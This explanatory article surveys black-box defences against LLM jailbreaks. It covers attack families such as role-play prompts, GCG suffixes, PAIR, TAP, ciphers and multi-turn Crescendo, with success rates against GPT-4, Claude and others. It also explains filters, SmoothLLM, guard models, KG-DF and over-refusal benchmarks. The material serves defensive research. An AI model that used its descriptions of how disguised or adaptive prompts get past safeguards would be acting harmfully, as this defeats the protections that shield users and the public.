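# Black-box defences against jailbreaks and how they fare against adaptive attackers

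## What is a jailbreak, and what can a defence do without seeing inside the model?

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a large language model to produce content that its safety training would make it refuse, such as help with a weapon or malicious software. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT began to circulate on social media soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and developers have been patching their models against new ones ever since. A black-box defence protects a model (the target model) using only its input and output text and, in some cases, the probabilities the model assigned to that text. It needs no access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt).

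Some commercial models are much harder to jailbreak than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Jailbreaks also vary in severity, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading them by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

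### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. The resulting base model doesn't consistently refuse requests. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly, until it tends to refuse harmful requests. This further training doesn't remove what the base model learned.

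In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training had mostly changed the opening words of Llama-2-7B's answers. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's safety-trained version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. That figure fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with the most effective refusal phrase. The two models' predictions for each token of a harmful answer also differed widely over the first few tokens and much less after that. Little therefore prevented the safety-trained model from completing a harmful answer once it had begun without refusing.

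Reasoning models complicate this picture because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether these models decide to refuse before or during that reasoning. For each of 1,946 prompts, they had four open models write five chains of thought and then five answers to each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain, so at least part of the decision forms while the model reasons. OpenAI has also changed what it rewards in training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a scheme, used for GPT-5, that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then rewards the product of the two scores. An answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward however helpful it is, and a cautious general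 answer can get more than a flat refusal.

OpenAI made the change because refusal depended too much on wording. Its earlier model o3 refused a technical question in one phrasing and fully answered it in another. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had offered two explanations for such failures. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict so that refusing becomes the less likely continuation. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 drawn from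 the developers' own safety testing.

Both explanations are still hypotheses, though they are the leading ones. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for particular failures as still poorly understood. Recent results give both explanations some support. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found in a small test, with 70 prompts and one open model, that combining techniques that mostly failed alone raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) reports that models can keep unsafe behaviours from the base model even after learning to reason about safety from a stronger model.

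### The main families of attack

The oldest jailbreaks are hand-written role-play prompts, in which the user asks the model to speak as a character who supposedly isn't bound by the model's rules. They require no special tools and spread easily because anyone can copy them.

Optimised suffixes are found by computer search. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly alters the string to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The result often looks like gibberish. The search needs the model's weights, but Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, ran it on small open models and then tried the suffixes on closed ones. Trying several suffixes per request, they succeeded on 86.6% of 388 harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4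 and 2.1% to Claude 2.

A second language model can also do the rewriting. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model proposes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a score, and tries again. PAIR used at most 90 queries per request, compared with roughly 256,000 for GCG. It jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of requests and Gemini Pro on 73%, but never succeeded against Claude 2. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which adds a step that discards weak candidates before they reach the target. TAP succeeded on more than 80% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

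Encoded and code-like prompts hide the request in a cipher, a less common language or what looks like a programming task. The model can still interpret the request, which makes these prompts the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation. One such attack, Crescendo, starts with harmless messages and gradually moves towards the real goal, so a filter that checks each message separately may flag none of them.

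Some of these families have lost more of their effectiveness than others. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried 19 attacks on 100 harmful goals. Role-play prompts achieved none of the goals with GPT-4o and at most one with Claude Sonnet 4, fewer than plain requests, which achieved seven and five. The strongest disguised prompt achieved 98 with GPT-4o and 60 with Claude Sonnet 4. It had 36 attempts per goal and role play had five, but plain requests with 36 attempts achieved only eight and six, so the extra attempts explain little of the difference. Both models are old by now, and I wouldn't apply the exact figures to current ones.

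An attack from any family can be static, with a prompt fixed in advance, or adaptive, with a prompt that the attacker revises to counter the particular defence. A defence that stops nearly all static attacks may stop few adaptive ones.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. In an injection, a third party plants instructions for the model in material it will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and gives leaked private data and unauthorised emails as typical harms of injection. The security organisation OWASP, which Luo and Han follow, instead counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection.

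The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters because evidence about defences comes from both. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, some for each problem. Many of the defence techniques and attack methods overlap, but a result on one problem is only partial evidence about the other. An injected instruction to forward a document, for example, may be harmless in itself, so a filter that looks for harmful content would miss it.

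### Who has access to what

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With text only, a person can send prompts and read the replies. With text and token probabilities, the person also sees the probability the model assigned to each token, which only some providers supply. With full internals, or white-box access, the person has the weights and activations and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output.

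The literature uses "black-box" to describe both the attacker's access and the defender's, and the two can differ. Luo and Han use it for the attacker, who gets only text in their tests. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), uses it for the defender, calling a defence black-box if it can protect a model whose internals are inaccessible. *DoubtProbe*, by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), defines each one's access separately. The attacker can submit any text and observe the final outcome, but learns nothing about the defence's intermediate steps. The defender has the prompt and its own analysis of that prompt, but cannot see the target model's activations.

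A "black-box defence" may face an attacker who knows far more than the defender. If the target is an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run a search like GCG on it. Attackers can do the same to the many filters that rely on a guard model (a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe) with public weights. Even an attacker with text-only access to a closed system can develop an attack on an open model first, as Zou and colleagues did.

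### Where a defence can act, and who needs one

A defence can act before the target model runs, by blocking a prompt or rewriting it into something safer. Blocking a prompt saves the compute of running the larger target model, but the defence has to assess the request without access to the answer it would have produced.

A defence can also run in parallel with the model. DoubtProbe (Yin et al.) sends each prompt to the target model and the defence at the same time, and holds back the answer until the defence has decided whether to release it. The user therefore waits only as long as the slower of the two takes.

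A defence can also check the output. This has an advantage because a disguised request often leads to an undisguised answer, but the check has to wait for that answer. Some output checks also send the target several altered copies of the prompt, on the theory that small changes will break a fragile jailbreak but not an honest question. This multiplies the number of queries. Wang and colleagues also survey defences that read the model's activations or gradients, but these generally need white-box access, which a black-box defender lacks.

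The typical user of a black-box defence is a firm that builds a product, such as a tutoring service, on a model it can reach only through an API, an interface for sending requests from one program to another. The firm can't retrain the model or inspect its activations, and it may not know what safeguards the provider runs. Those safeguards can be very weak. FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain tested, and that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

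### Four measures and one table

Suppose a firm tests an input filter on 100 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that end in a response judged harmful. It can be lower than the share of attacks that get past the filter, because the target model may refuse some of them. If the filter lets through 20 of 100 attacks, and the model refuses 8 and answers the other 12 harmfully, the ASR is 12%. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each response is harmful, and judges make mistakes.

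The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that the defended system wrongly refuses. If a filter blocks 10 of 200 harmless requests and the target model answers the other 190, the FPR is 5%. The FPR needs to be considered alongside the attack success rate (ASR), because a filter that blocks everything has an ASR of zero but an FPR of 100%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocks (80 out of 100, or 0.80), and precision is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful (80 out of 90, or about 0.89). F1 is then 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.84. Unlike the FPR, F1 depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test. If one in a thousand live requests were harmful, the same filter would block 80 harmful prompts and 4,995 harmless ones out of every 100,000, and its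 F1 would drop to about 0.03.

Many filters produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to block. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table records only one threshold, so it can't be used to calculate an AUC. A filter with a high AUC can still have a poor catch rate at the very low FPRs that a public service needs.

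### The common test sets

AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are mainly lists of harmful goals in plain language, which an attack method then disguises. AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, has 500 harmful strings that the attacker tries to make a model reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Later researchers found duplicates in it. HarmBench has several hundred behaviours, including requests for copyrighted text and requests with a passage of context, and it provides its own judge model. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, ten in each of ten categories, and 100 harmless requests on matching themes.

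WildGuardTest is mainly a test set for guard models. It contains harmful and harmless prompts, some plain and some adversarial, with model responses. Human annotators labelled each prompt and response for harm, and each response for whether it was a refusal.

XSTest and OR-Bench test for excessive refusal. XSTest consists of safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process, with unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench is a much larger, machine-written collection of harmless prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, plus a smaller set of toxic ones. Some researchers also measure false positives on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions. A low false positive rate on AlpacaEval suggests that ordinary users will rarely notice the filter, but it is weak evidence of how the filter will treat a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about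 malware.

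## Can a filter recognise an attack from the text of the prompt?

A filter can recognise an attack when the prompt contains telltale text, such as a run of gibberish or a role-play script already in circulation, but a fluent, newly written prompt may contain none. Researchers have tried three main approaches. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is. SmoothLLM alters the prompt slightly to see whether the attack still works. A guard model is trained on labelled examples. The first two methods date from 2023 and are now used mainly as baselines for newer defences, while guard models are widely used.

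### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt x of t tokens, the formula is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The model that does the scoring needn't be the target model, so a firm that reaches its target only through an API can still use the filter.

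Ordinary English has low perplexity because language models learn to predict it. A GCG suffix has high perplexity because the search chooses each token for its effect on the target's answer, whether or not it follows naturally from the last. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 GCG prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small open model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All scored above 200 except a few whose suffix was still the row of exclamation marks that the search starts from. Alon and Kamfonas also scored 79 jailbreaks written by people, which had perplexities much like those of ordinary text.

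Harmless prompts can also have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 of them, and some had ten times the perplexity of the GCG prompts. These were typically short phrases or prompts containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Since GCG prompts are long and many of these harmless ones were very short, they trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in the test data, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

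Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used a simple threshold instead. They set it at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so that the filter would flag an added suffix but not the request alone. Across five open models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed. In a second version, they scored each run of ten tokens separately, so that a long, readable request couldn't mask a short stretch of gibberish. No GCG prompts passed this version. The first version also flagged 6% of the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval, and the second flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered that far too many to block, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

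Later tests have been less favourable. *KG-DF* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a perplexity filter with its own defence, which relies on a knowledge graph. On the open model Vicuna-7B, the filter cut the success rate of GCG only from 88% to 63%, that of TAP from 34% to 31% and that of PAIR from 88% to 81%. It also wrongly refused 15% of harmless prompts. On GPT-4 it made no difference to TAP or PAIR. The filter's weak results against TAP and PAIR are unsurprising, because a language model writes those prompts, and another language model usually assigns such text a high probability.

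The GCG result is harder to reconcile with the near-perfect score that Jain and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues also got a poor result. Their filter let through 62% of GCG prompts and every prompt from eight other attacks. Both teams set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of reference requests, but Wang and colleagues used requests from JailbreakBench and scored the prompts with a different model. Under this rule, one oddly worded request can raise the threshold enough to let most suffixes through, which may account for much of the gap. In any case, a perplexity filter's results on GCG depend heavily on how the operator sets it up.

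Attackers also learned to write readable suffixes. Jain and colleagues tried adding low perplexity to GCG's objective, and found that the attack stopped working before it could reliably pass the ten-token filter. Later methods such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter produce suffixes that are both effective and fluent. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, designed a successor to the perplexity filter with these in mind. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A single surprising token proves little, so the detector looks for a sustained rise:

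1. It takes the median entropy over the operator's fixed system prompt as a baseline, and also measures the typical spread around it.
2. For each token t of the user's message, it computes Zₜ, the number of spreads by which the entropy exceeds the baseline.
3. It keeps a running total, Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), where k is an allowance that the researchers set to zero in their main tests.
4. It raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold.

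Tokens below the baseline pull the total back towards zero, so the effect of a brief spike fades, while a long suffix keeps raising the total. The point where the total last left zero also gives an estimate of where the suffix begins.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity performed close to chance, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six open models. The new detector's F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best version of the windowed filter. Most of the gain came from the running total rather than from entropy. Replacing entropy with each token's improbability in the running total raised F1 on Llama-2-7B from 0.82 to 0.87.

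These are modest gains on a deliberately difficult test. The published figures for Llama-2-7B imply that the detector flagged roughly one harmless prompt in five at its best F1, which would be far too many to block. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using it to choose which prompts a guard model should check. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this cut calls to two versions of Llama Guard by 17–22% without lowering F1. The method detects only suffixes and needs token probabilities.

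### SmoothLLM

GCG suffixes are fragile as well as strange. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, but that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in each suffix could bring both figures below 1%. SmoothLLM exploits this fragility, since a few typing errors rarely spoil an honest question:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt.
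2. In each copy it randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters. It can replace scattered characters, replace one continuous block or insert extra ones. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defence doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
3. It sends every copy to the target model and collects the N answers.
4. It checks each answer for signs of a successful jailbreak, for instance by searching for keywords.
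5. It takes a majority vote, then returns a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

The vote magnifies the effect of the typing errors. With ten copies, an attack must work on at least six to win. If each altered copy had an independent 10% chance of working, the attack would win about once in 7,000 attempts. If each had an 80% chance, it would win 97% of the time. Robey and colleagues derive a mathematical guarantee from this kind of reasoning, but the guarantee assumes that the suffix is fragile. In their experiments, replacing scattered characters kept the success rate of GCG below 1% on both models when more than six copies were used.

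PAIR, TAP and role-play prompts persuade the model through their meaning, which often survives a few typing errors. In tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues found that on Vicuna-7B it cut success rates from 88% to 14% for GCG and from 88% to 39% for PAIR, but only from 34% to 28% for TAP. On GPT-4, however, they found that it cut PAIR's success rate from 34% to 3%, a much larger effect than Robey and colleagues saw. So some fluent attacks are fragile too, and which ones survive depends on the target model and the details of the test.

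The worst result comes from the broadest comparison, in which Wang and colleagues ran nine attacks on Llama-3-8B. The average success rate was higher with SmoothLLM (30.3%) than with no defence (23.7%). The whole increase is due to ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Without it, the averages are 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% with no defence. SmoothLLM did reduce the success rate of GCG, the attack it was mainly designed to stop, from 13% to 2%.

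SmoothLLM calls the target model N times for every prompt, including harmless ones. Even two copies reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 98% to between 14% and 40%, depending on the kind of change. Changing characters also makes the answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. It is less clear how often SmoothLLM refuses harmless requests, because the published false positive rates conflict.

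*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the copies and the vote but replaces the typing errors with rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases. This works better against fluent attacks, because a rewrite can remove a persuasive framing that typing errors would leave intact, but the defender must also generate the rewrites. The wider field has moved away from looking for strange or fragile text. Wang and colleagues describe a progression from measuring a prompt's perplexity to classifying its meaning, and then to using models that reason about its intent.

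### How guard models learn

Most guard models are language models trained further on prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe. Many also name a category of harm. Companies with closed models run their own guards too, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but anyone can download and test the open ones. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared nine open guards from six families. Sizes are in millions (M) or billions (B) of weights.

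| Guard model | Built on | What it labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 | Harmful prompts and responses |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Llama 4 Scout | Harmful prompts and responses, including images |
| WildGuard (7B) | Mistral 7B | Harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | Gemma 2 | Sexual content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | Qwen3 | Safe, controversial or unsafe prompts and responses, with a category of harm; refusals |
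| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (22M, 86M) | DeBERTa models | Jailbreaks and prompt injections |

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes in detail how the team trained its guard model. The training set has 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, some from human annotators and some synthetic. To produce harmful prompts, the team gave language models a list of keywords for each category of harm. They also produced harmless prompts with similar wording, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat a phrase such as "how to make" as a sign of harm. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the team got those from base models. Several Qwen models then voted on whether each unlabelled example was safe, and their combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled sample.

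To assign the "controversial" label, the team trained strict and lenient versions of the guard by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, and applied the label wherever the two disagreed. An operator can then treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team also built a streaming version that checks each token of an answer as the target model writes it. This avoids waiting for the complete answer but is slightly less accurate.

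The two modes differ only in how they treat borderline prompts, and their results show how much a guard's score depends on how a test set labels those prompts. On the Aegis test set, the largest Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The model's reported average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets uses the better mode for each set. An operator has to pick one mode without knowing which set the traffic will resemble, and either mode alone averages about 86, roughly level with WildGuard's 85.8.

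### What the benchmark scores show

Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode throughout, which makes for a fairer comparison. Their test used five sets of labelled prompts. HHI contains harmful and harmless instructions that look alike. OpenAI's moderation set and the two Aegis sets cover a broad range of harmful content. WildGuardTest is the one that they chose to test resistance to jailbreaks. The F1 scores, out of 100, were:

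| Guard model | HHI | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.6 | 68.6 | 88.2 | 83.1 | 89.7 | 85.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 98.7 | 72.1 | 87.5 | 80.9 | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 98.7 | 68.4 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 89.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 98.1 | 66.1 | 88.5 | 81.6 | 88.4 | 84.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.5 | 79.2 | 64.9 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 78.9 |
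| Llama Guard 4 12B | 94.0 | 73.7 | 60.7 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 62.9 | 78.3 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 52.5 | 66.9 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 63.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 41.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | 66.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7.7 | 32.9 | 21.5 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard model scored within about a point of the largest. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but scored lower on all five sets. Its developers trained it on images as well as text, so a text-only test doesn't show everything it can do. ShieldGemma covers only four categories of harm, which probably explains part of its low score on WildGuardTest. WildGuard may have had an advantage on that set because the same team created both.

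F1 also obscures how often a filter blocks harmless prompts from ordinary users. Wang and colleagues found that WildGuard, when it screened prompts, had one of the higher false positive rates among the defences they compared. Guard models also take time to run. Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured about half a second per prompt for the first two versions of Llama Guard on a high-end GPU.

### Detecting attacks and detecting harm

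Prompt Guard's very poor scores come from testing it on a task that Meta didn't build it for. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first version as a filter that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. Meta trained the second version on a large collection of known attacks of both kinds, according to its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The five test sets instead measure whether a filter can recognise harmful content in a prompt.

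Prompt Guard is meant to detect tricks, while a harm detector is meant to detect harmful requests, so the two should disagree on many prompts. A plain request for malware is harmful but contains no trick, so Prompt Guard should let it through and a harm detector should flag it. If a well-known role-play script ends by asking for a poem, Prompt Guard should flag it, but a harm detector should not, because answering it would do no harm.

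Prompt Guard's scores of 0.2 to 1.5 on Aegis and OpenAI's moderation set therefore mean that it flagged almost none of the harmful prompts, as one would expect if few of them contained an attack. It did better on WildGuardTest, where many prompts are disguised. Its higher scores on HHI, 63.1 and 66.0, probably don't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because that set seems to be half harmful and a filter that blocked everything would score 66.7. The same mismatch affects perplexity filters, which averaged an F1 of only 23 to 37 across the five sets when Yang and colleagues ran them with eight different models.

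Prompt Guard 2 does far better on its own task. Groq, which hosts the model, reports in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* that it catches 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, this version also has a modified tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to resist tricks such as inserting spaces within words. The training also penalises excessive confidence that a harmless prompt is harmless, to improve precision on unfamiliar text. The model reads only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning each part.

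A filter that ignores plain harmful requests does little damage if the target model refuses them anyway. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the first Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful requests in Bengali, but Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of them. The filter blocked all 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from real use, which reduced their success rate from 7.8% to zero. A firm whose target model has weak safeguards needs a filter that also recognises harmful requests.

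A high F1 on plain harmful requests is weak evidence that a guard stops jailbreaks, since a well-trained target would refuse most of those requests without help. A guard is most useful when a disguised request has already got past the target, and it then has to detect the harm behind the same disguise. Wang and colleagues found that WildGuard, when screening prompts, missed only 6% of those produced by TAP but half of those produced by DrAttack, which breaks a harmful request into less suspicious pieces. Prompt Guard missed 94% of the prompts from each attack. Meta built it to detect attacks, but these apparently didn't resemble its training examples closely enough.

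## Can a knowledge graph expose a disguised harmful request?

Liu and colleagues designed KG-DF to get past a prompt's disguise by reducing the prompt to a few keywords and looking them up in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of entity, relation and entity, such as [Paris, is the capital of, France]. KG-DF then adds the closest facts to the prompt as a warning. KG-DF stopped nearly every attack in its tests, but a plain safety reminder with no graph stopped many of the same attacks, and the tests don't make clear how much the graph adds.

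### How KG-DF works

The graph has a safety part, with 16 categories such as fraud, malware and hate speech, and a general part, with 15 subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Each category has about eight branches. Economic harm, for instance, includes tax fraud and price manipulation. The general part is meant to improve answers to harmless questions. Liu and colleagues built the graph in three stages:

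1. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences about each branch. The instructions asked for concrete facts, such as typical behaviour, legal consequences and ethical debates.
2. GPT-3.5 converted the sentences into triples.
3. Another model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converted each triple into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

When a user sends a prompt, KG-DF goes through five steps:

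1. GPT-3.5 extracts keywords that capture what the user wants.
2. The embedding model converts the keywords into an embedding.
3. KG-DF compares this embedding with that of every triple and picks the closest.
4. It attaches the closest triples to the original prompt, under the label "warning".
5. The target model restates the warning as a sentence, judges whether the prompt conflicts with it, and then refuses or answers.

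Step 3 uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos θ = (V₁ · V₂) / (‖V₁‖ × ‖V₂‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. KG-DF doesn't need access to the target model's internals.

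### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a short story in which a pharmacist explains in detail how to fake a sick note. The extractor should ignore the story and return something like "fake sick note". Suppose also that the graph has only three triples and that each embedding has only three numbers, where real ones have thousands. The keywords have the embedding (2, 1, 2), which has a length of √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The invented triples also have length 3, so each dot product is divided by 9:

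| Triple | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| [forged document, is a form of, fraud] | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0.89 |
| [flu, improves with, rest] | (1, −2, 2) | 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 | 0.44 |
| [short story, is a form of, fiction] | (−2, 2, 1) | −4 + 2 + 2 = 0 | 0 |

KG-DF picks the triple about fraud and attaches it to the request for a story. The target model writes a sentence such as "Forging a document is a form of fraud", compares the request with it, and should then refuse. If another user asked how long to rest with flu, the closest triple would be the one about rest, so the model should find no conflict and answer. The formula sets no minimum similarity, so even a harmless prompt gets its closest facts as a "warning".

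The target model, not the graph, makes the final decision. A request for a story doesn't literally contradict a fact about fraud, so the model has to infer that answering would help someone commit fraud. It also still receives the original, disguised prompt.

### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues disguised harmful requests from AdvBench with GCG, TAP and PAIR, and used XSTest to measure the false positive rate (FPR) and the quality of answers. This table compares KG-DF against no defence and against Self-Reminder, which adds a plain safety reminder to the prompt. All figures are percentages.

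| Target model | Defence | ASR, GCG | ASR, TAP | ASR, PAIR | FPR | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 88 | 34 | 88 | – | 76 |
| | Self-Reminder | 0 | 11 | 18 | 8 | 73 |
| | KG-DF | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 88 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 64 | 10 | 4 | – | 79 |
| | Self-Reminder | 12 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 73 |
| | KG-DF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | None | 36 | 10 | 8 | – | 83 |
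| | Self-Reminder | 28 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 78 |
| | KG-DF | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 86 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | – | 19 | 63 | – | 81 |
| | Self-Reminder | – | 4 | 9 | 8 | 76 |
| | KG-DF | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | None | – | 20 | 34 | – | 82 |
| | Self-Reminder | – | 2 | 4 | 7 | 79 |
| | KG-DF | – | 0 | 0 | 4 | 89 |

KG-DF matched or beat Self-Reminder on every measure, although some attacks rarely worked even without a defence. All five target models are now old. The false positive rates of 3–8% are fairly low for XSTest, whose safe questions sound alarming. However, Liu and colleagues give no such rates for the undefended models, so it is unclear how many of these refusals KG-DF caused.

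The rise in answer quality is more surprising, since most defences make answers worse. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the general part of the graph. They may be right, but they didn't test KG-DF without that part, and writing a sentence before answering could also change the answer. GPT-4 also seems unlikely to gain much from facts written by GPT-3.5, a weaker model.

KG-DF took 7.1 seconds per prompt, compared with 2.5 for Self-Reminder and 3.1 for SmoothLLM. These times probably include the target model's answer, because the perplexity filter took 3.7 seconds and computing perplexity alone is much faster. KG-DF also cost roughly a dollar for every 8,000 prompts, so the delay would matter more to most firms than the cost.

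### How much does the graph contribute?

Self-Reminder is a useful comparison because it also adds text to the prompt but retrieves no facts. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They placed the user's message between two short reminders to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content. Either reminder alone worked less well. Versions that warned or praised the model also worked, so a generic warning can reduce jailbreaks without any facts about the request.

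Xie and colleagues combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful instructions. Self-Reminder cut the attack success rate from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT, from 20% to 5% on GPT-4 and from 14% to 5% on Llama-2-13B. On Vicuna-13B the rate fell only from 87% to 70%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder works only if the model has already had safety training, which Vicuna's developers didn't emphasise.

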